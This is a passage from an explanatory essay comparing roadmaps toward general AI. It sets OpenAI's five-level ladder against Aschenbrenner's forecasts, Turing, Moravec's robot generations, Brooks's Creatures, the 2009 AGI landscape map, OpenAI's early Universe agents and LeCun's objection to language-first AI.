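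The essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, bases this forecast on two kinds of progress. One is growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were more computing power. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, enough for another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought that jump would probably produce models that outperform people with doctorates.

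He called the other kind "unhobbling", which meant removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He cited a METR result in which agents built on the same GPT-4 base model succeeded at 5% of tasks with no further training, 20% with the training GPT-4 had at its release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools and software. Developers had therefore made the model a much better agent without more pretraining.

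Turning a chatbot into a co-worker would take three improvements of this kind:

- The model has to learn about its employer, as a new member of staff does in the first month.
- It has to think for much longer, make plans and correct its errors.
- It has to be able to use a computer as a person does.

Reasoning is part of the second improvement. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred word fragments when thinking. For a person who thinks at 100 fragments a minute, that is a few minutes' work. A 40-hour week would take 240,000 fragments, and several months would take millions. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to keep reasoning for longer. OpenAI released o1 about three months later.

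So he expected reasoning to help agents for much the same reason Altman did, but he thought all three improvements could proceed at the same time, without models having to complete reasoning first. He also thought unhobbling might disappoint and leave the world with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Such a chatbot would resemble a level 2 system that never reaches level 3, so he regarded expertise and agency as separable.

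The list has been fairly accurate. Within a year, OpenAI was selling both a reasoning model and a computer-using agent. Learning about an employer has been harder in at least one case, where Andon Labs' shop manager, Luna, forgot one of its own policies.

The step from co-worker to researcher needs less explanation, because people can do AI research at a computer, so an agent good enough to replace remote workers could in principle do it too. The next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, treats this step as decisive because automated researchers might make ten years of progress in algorithms in less than one, and then produce systems far more intelligent than people. Aschenbrenner considered several obstacles, including limited computing power for experiments and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, but judged that none would definitely slow this down.

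Aschenbrenner's researcher shares some features of OpenAI's innovator, but its subject is narrower and the reason for its place in the order is more specific. It comes after the agent because research is one of the agent's jobs. This argument depends on the assumption that an agent which can do most remote work can also do research. Kirgis and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt this, since their agents were better at engineering than at research. Kannegieter made a broader criticism, arguing that several assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 needed more scrutiny.

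### Evidence of influence

Two roadmaps from 2023 or 2024 could have a similar order without one having influenced the other, because everyone who drew one up had seen the same chatbots and early attempts at agents.

OpenAI is not known to have credited any earlier roadmap. One circumstantial link is the comparison with a beginner in level 1 of OpenAI's unpublished paper, which is close to the definition of Emerging AGI in *Levels of AGI*. *Levels of AGI* had been public for ten months when OpenAI wrote the September 2024 version of its paper. OpenAI's July document, with its five kinds of activity, looks much less like *Levels of AGI*. Goldman's report in Fortune (2024) called Google DeepMind's ladder "very different" from OpenAI's.

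The other link is that Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He may have picked up ideas there that later went into the ladder, or contributed some himself, but no published evidence shows either.

### The roadmaps beside OpenAI's levels

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each OpenAI level. Many of the matches are loose, because the roadmaps measure different things.

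| Roadmap | Chatbots | Reasoners | Agents | Innovators | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Levels 2–4, where the computer offers options | None | Levels 5–10, where it acts | None | None |
| SAE driving levels | None | None | Levels 3–5, for driving only | None | None |
| Bisk and colleagues | Scope 2, internet text | None | Scope 4, embodiment | None | None |
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Emerging AGI | None | None | None | None |
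| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Level 2, consultant | None | Level 5, agent | Level 4, if protein folding counts | None |
| *How Far Are We From AGI* | Level 1, the systems of 2024 | None | None | Level 3, if self-improvement counts | None |
| Situational Awareness | Chatbot | Part of the step to agents | Agent-like co-worker | Automated AI researcher | None |

Only OpenAI's ladder makes reasoning a separate stage below action. In July 2024, the company was about to release a reasoning model, so its plans may explain the separate stage just as well as any theory about what agents need.

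OpenAI's ladder is also the only one with an organization at the top. Aschenbrenner came closest when he imagined millions of automated researchers, but he treated them as copies of one kind of worker and did not ask how they would be managed. The Decoder equated level 5 with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which Morris and colleagues had matched to Virtuoso AGI. If both comparisons are right, a system in the 99th percentile on most tasks could do the work of an organization, although percentiles measure only individual skill.

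## Roadmaps that put perception and action first

Many AI researchers have proposed that a machine first learn to perceive and act, and only later to reason, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's order. In its first years, OpenAI itself worked mainly on systems that act.

### Turing's two routes

At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where to start in building machines that could compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He wrote that many people would start with a very abstract activity such as chess. Another approach was to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought that "both approaches should be tried".

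The chess route starts with something like OpenAI's level 2, and the other route starts with perception. Neither starts with conversation, which OpenAI put on the lowest level but Turing made the final test, now called the Turing test.

Turing wanted to teach a machine partly because programming everything would take too long. He thought a machine might need up to a billion binary digits of storage to pass his test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to fill it. A program that resembled a child's mind might be much shorter, and the machine could be taught the rest.

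Turing did not think a machine needed legs or eyes to be taught. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions, which a machine can do by exchanging text with people.

Turing also doubted that reward and punishment could do most of the teaching, because a pupil taught only this way gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Suppose a machine that knows no English has to reproduce a poem of 1,000 letters, and its teacher may only answer yes or no. Picking one letter out of 26 takes at least log₂ 26, or about 4.7, answers on average, so the poem takes at least about 4,700. A teacher who could dictate the poem would not need to give these answers. Turing concluded that the machine also needs another channel, such as a language in which it can receive orders. OpenAI's first agents,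 66 years later, were also limited by how little information rewards carry.

### Moravec's robot generations

Turing suspected that visual impressions fill most of the brain's storage and that the higher kinds of thinking use very little of it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a roadmap on a similar idea.

By 1965, computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the shock that followed. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had produced two computers ranked among the world's top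 100 chess players, but the best robot available for moving the pieces was unreliable.

Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Seeing and moving have kept animals alive for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. He estimated that the computers of 1991 were about a million times better than people at arithmetic, roughly equal to them in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

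If that is right, machines should reason before they can move around a house. But Moravec put reasoning last when he forecast four generations of general-purpose robots. The table shows the dates he gave in 1991 and the computing power he assigned to each generation in *Rise of the Robots* (1999).

| Generation | Expected dates | Comparable animal | Instructions per second | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
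| First | 2000–2010 | Lizard | 5 billion | Finds its way and handles objects, following a fixed program |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Mouse | 100 billion | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 trillion | Rehearses its actions in a simulation |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Human | 100 trillion | Reasons and generalizes |

Moravec based his estimate of the human brain's computing power on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges and motion, ten times a second. Good software needs at least 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuits, so he multiplied by 75,000 to get 75 trillion instructions per second, which he rounded up to 100 trillion.

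His example of how the generations differ is a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot keeps banging it until someone moves the work or changes the program. A second-generation robot becomes less likely after each collision to repeat the choice that led to it, so it gradually switches to its other hand. A third-generation robot makes its mistakes in simulation and gets the job right the first time it actually cooks.

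Moravec expected other researchers to keep improving reasoning programs in the meantime. Those programs worked from small amounts of clear, correct information prepared by people, and a camera produces far too much noisy data for them. A third-generation robot's simulation would contain tidy facts that a reasoning program could use, such as that there is a knife on the counter. He put reasoning last because a robot can't apply it without perception, even though a computer can reason well on its own. His argument is sound for a kitchen robot, but an agent that edits files already receives tidy facts as text, so it avoids most of this problem.

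The order of Moravec's generations also depends largely on one shared cause, the growth of computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. On that view, each generation needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever came before it. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

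Moravec expected the first generation of robots, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010, but the home robots on sale that year did little more than clean floors. Language models learned to solve hard mathematics problems before any robot could do most housework. This order fits Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement better than it fits his forecast.

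He did agree with OpenAI about what comes last. Once robots could reason, he expected that robot scientists would make most discoveries and that there would be companies with no human employees, but he didn't say which would come first.

### Brooks's creatures

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed building complete acting systems, which he called Creatures, and extending them a little at a time. A Creature consists of parts that work in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, with no central reasoning part.

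A simple robot of this kind might have one part that steers it away from nearby objects and another that makes it wander. An engineer could later add a third that heads for open doorways. The robot is a working agent from the start, and the engineer can test it in a real building after every addition. No part has to form a complete picture of the room before the robot moves.

Brooks's other paper of that year, *Intelligence without reason*, criticizes the usual approach of starting from thought. He argued that people know about thought only through introspection, and that the conventions AI researchers had adopted for the inputs and outputs of reasoning can't account for large parts of intelligence. For example, if a programmer tells a planning program that the door is open, the program never has to recognize an open door.

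He reported that a series of his robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. These robots fit OpenAI's brief description of level 3 agents, "systems that can take actions", more than thirty years before o1. They show that not all action requires advanced reasoning. But they could not carry out a request such as planning a trip, so they are weak evidence about agents that handle complex requests for a user.

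The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without using robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there cost less and require less expertise. OpenAI's agents are closer to Etzioni's proposal than to Brooks's, since they act on websites and files. This matters for the order of capabilities because software agents avoid the tasks that Moravec found hardest for machines.

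### A map without a route

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) came out of an October 2009 meeting at the University of Tennessee, where researchers with a wide range of approaches met to plan a roadmap to human-level AI. The group drew a map on which different projects could take different routes, whereas a technology roadmap usually shows a single line of milestones.

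One axis of the map comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Until about age two, children learn to perceive and move. From two to six, they acquire language and mental images. They then master basic logic and arithmetic, and from adolescence they can reason about hypothetical events. OpenAI's ladder also puts language before reasoning, but it puts action after both instead of first.

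The other axis comes from Lev Vygotsky, whose theory fits the ladder better. He proposed that thought begins when children think out loud, and that this speech gradually becomes silent. A chain of thought is loosely similar, since a language model also works through a problem in words. But by the time children talk to themselves, they have already spent years handling objects.

Adams and colleagues listed 14 broad areas of competence and considered ordering them, but decided against it. Projects were pursuing the same abilities in radically different orders, so any fixed sequence would have favoured some projects and discouraged the collaboration the group wanted. Researchers who used logic tended to start with language and inference and leave perception for later. Those who worked on robots that develop like children, or on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), often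 assumed that perception and movement should come first.

Language models are a product of deep learning, but they gained capabilities in the order that Adams and colleagues associated with logic. So even experts in 2012 could not have predicted the order from the method.

The map's milestones are scenarios in which to test a system, among them:

- learning to play video games that its developers have never seen
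- taking part in a preschool, as a robot or in a virtual world
- working through a grade school reading course and passing the usual tests
- attending a high school class through a virtual classroom
- entering an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee.

The high school scenario lets a system skip perception, so researchers can study advanced learning before anyone has solved vision. Software supplies the classroom as a set of labelled objects, and hidden people may do the speech recognition if necessary. In the coffee test, the robot gets no such help. It has to find the kitchen, ask the householder questions and pour from a pot it has never seen, a task most ten-year-olds could do with a little practice.

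Adams and colleagues also quote a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray, who had drawn up requirements for human-level systems. If a design meets some of the requirements, engineers may not be able to extend it to the others without losing the ones it already meets. Whichever direction a roadmap takes, success on its first few levels therefore doesn't show that the same design can reach the rest.

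### OpenAI's first agents

Four of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, published *OpenAI technical goals* (2016) six months after they announced the company. As OpenAI's first measure of progress, they planned to assess intelligence by how well an agent achieves its user's goal in a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.

They named three projects. One was to get a commercially available robot to do basic housework. Another was to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask about anything ambiguous. The last was to build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. They did not rank the projects and expected progress on any of them to help the others.

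They also wrote that no promising method yet existed for holding a conversation or following complex instructions, and listed both among the more advanced goals in language. Eight years later, conversation was the lowest level of the ladder. An ability can look advanced until someone finds an easy way to achieve it, which is a reason for caution about the levels OpenAI has yet to reach.

In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform for training agents to use a computer as people do, with the pixels on a screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. Agents could practise on about a thousand games and other programs. It included 80 small browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received flight details and had to search for the flight on a recorded copy of a website. OpenAI hoped agents would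 one day manage people's email and calendars.

Jack Clark (2016) announced the release for OpenAI in his newsletter *Import AI*. He took the effort behind it as a sign that companies would now compete over environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

The agents did well where rewards came quickly. One learned the table-tennis game Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21. People scored −11, because the game ran at four times its usual speed. But OpenAI acknowledged that its agents began each new task knowing nothing. They pressed keys at random through tens of millions of trials until some presses happened to earn a reward.

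This is hopeless for many office tasks. Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row, and the page offers 20 places to click each time. A random agent would succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. An agent that already knows what a departure date is and gets each click right 80% of the time would succeed in about 11% of attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, it would have an 84% chance of at least one success to learn from.

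OpenAI partly remedied this at the time by training agents to imitate recordings of people, which worked on some browser tasks where trial and error had failed. In other tests, imitation gave an agent a sensible starting point for reinforcement learning. So the agents needed prior knowledge, but it didn't have to come from text.

OpenAI's best-known systems of this period avoided the shortage of rewards in other ways. In April 2019, a team of five agents beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2, after learning mostly by playing against copies of itself. That October, OpenAI showed a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Its neural network had practised in simulations whose physical properties varied randomly, much as Moravec's third-generation robot would. The network learned only how to turn the cube's faces, because an ordinary program could work out which ones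 to turn, and Moravec would have predicted that this reasoning was the easier part.

The video *OpenAI* includes a clip of Altman mentioning both systems at DevDay in 2024. He said it used to be very easy to tell that systems like these were not AGI.

### How language moved to the start

In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a neural network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned something about what the text meant from prediction alone, without any labels. The researchers found that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and by fixing the value of this "sentiment neuron" they could make the network write a favourable or an unfavourable review.

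OpenAI applied the idea on a larger scale with GPT in 2018. It trained the model to predict text from books, then adapted it to particular tasks with a little further training. In 2019, GPT-2 could do some tasks without the further training, and a year later GPT-3 could learn many new ones from a few examples in its prompt. The fixed datasets that Clark had thought less important supplied much of what Universe's agents had lacked.

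Altman's recollections make this sound more planned than the published goals do. He told Y Combinator that the flip chart listing unsupervised learning and "solve RL" also included a goal of never employing more than 120 people. He was recalling a meeting from about nine years earlier, and he said there had been many detours. The June 2016 goals mention generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, mainly as something that game-playing agents would need. The founders may well have had the right two ingredients in mind from the beginning, but that doesn't mean they expected unsupervised learning to be done on text.

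Andrej Karpathy, whom OpenAI credits with work on Universe's browser tasks, later said the project had come far too early. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that an agent clicking at random gets too few rewards to learn, and that it first needs the knowledge a language model acquires in pretraining. His explanation is consistent with the flight-booking arithmetic and with Turing's point about how little a reward can teach.

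Neither Karpathy's judgement nor the failures show that reasoning has to come before action. The agents of 2016 lacked a chain of thought, but they also lacked pretraining and used much smaller networks, so comparing them with OpenAI's Operator in 2025 can't show which of these caused the failures. Agents built on GPT-4 are better evidence, because they had pretraining but came before the reasoning models. In the METR result that Aschenbrenner cited, further training and better software made such agents far more successful without a new base model. Such software often has the model write out its thoughts, so some reasoning may have contributed. Still, useful agents did not require a reasoner in OpenAI's sense.

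The history therefore supports putting pretraining before both reasoners and agents. It says much less about which of the two should come next.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language is the wrong foundation for human-level AI because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and moving. In his view, a machine should learn how the world changes from video and other sensory data, then choose its actions by predicting their effects. Such a system would resemble Moravec's third-generation robots more than a chatbot. Bisk and colleagues similarly argued for learning from more than text.

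LeCun often compares the amounts of data. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of information about the world, but it doesn't show what a system can't learn from text. Much of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as what it saw the second before, while text contains only what people chose to write down.

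The main reply to these roadmaps is that language models have learned a great deal from text. In 1991, Moravec complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The Cyc project was trying to supply that kind of common sense by hand, and its staff expected to need more than 100 million statements about everyday things. Language models have since picked up much of this common sense from text that people wrote for other reasons, and few would now make the mistake with the bicycle. R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model that had seen only text, also learned to reason.

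These successes are mostly in work that people can do by reading and writing. They do little to answer LeCun's objection about tasks that require a body, such as the coffee test. Current models also learn from images, so their successes are no longer evidence of what models can learn from text alone. OpenAI's computer-using agents were not possible until models had that ability.

LeCun could therefore be right about robots even if OpenAI's order is a good forecast for work at a computer. Better reasoning may not help a house-cleaning robot much until it can perceive and move well. OpenAI planned such a robot in 2016, but none of its five levels requires one.
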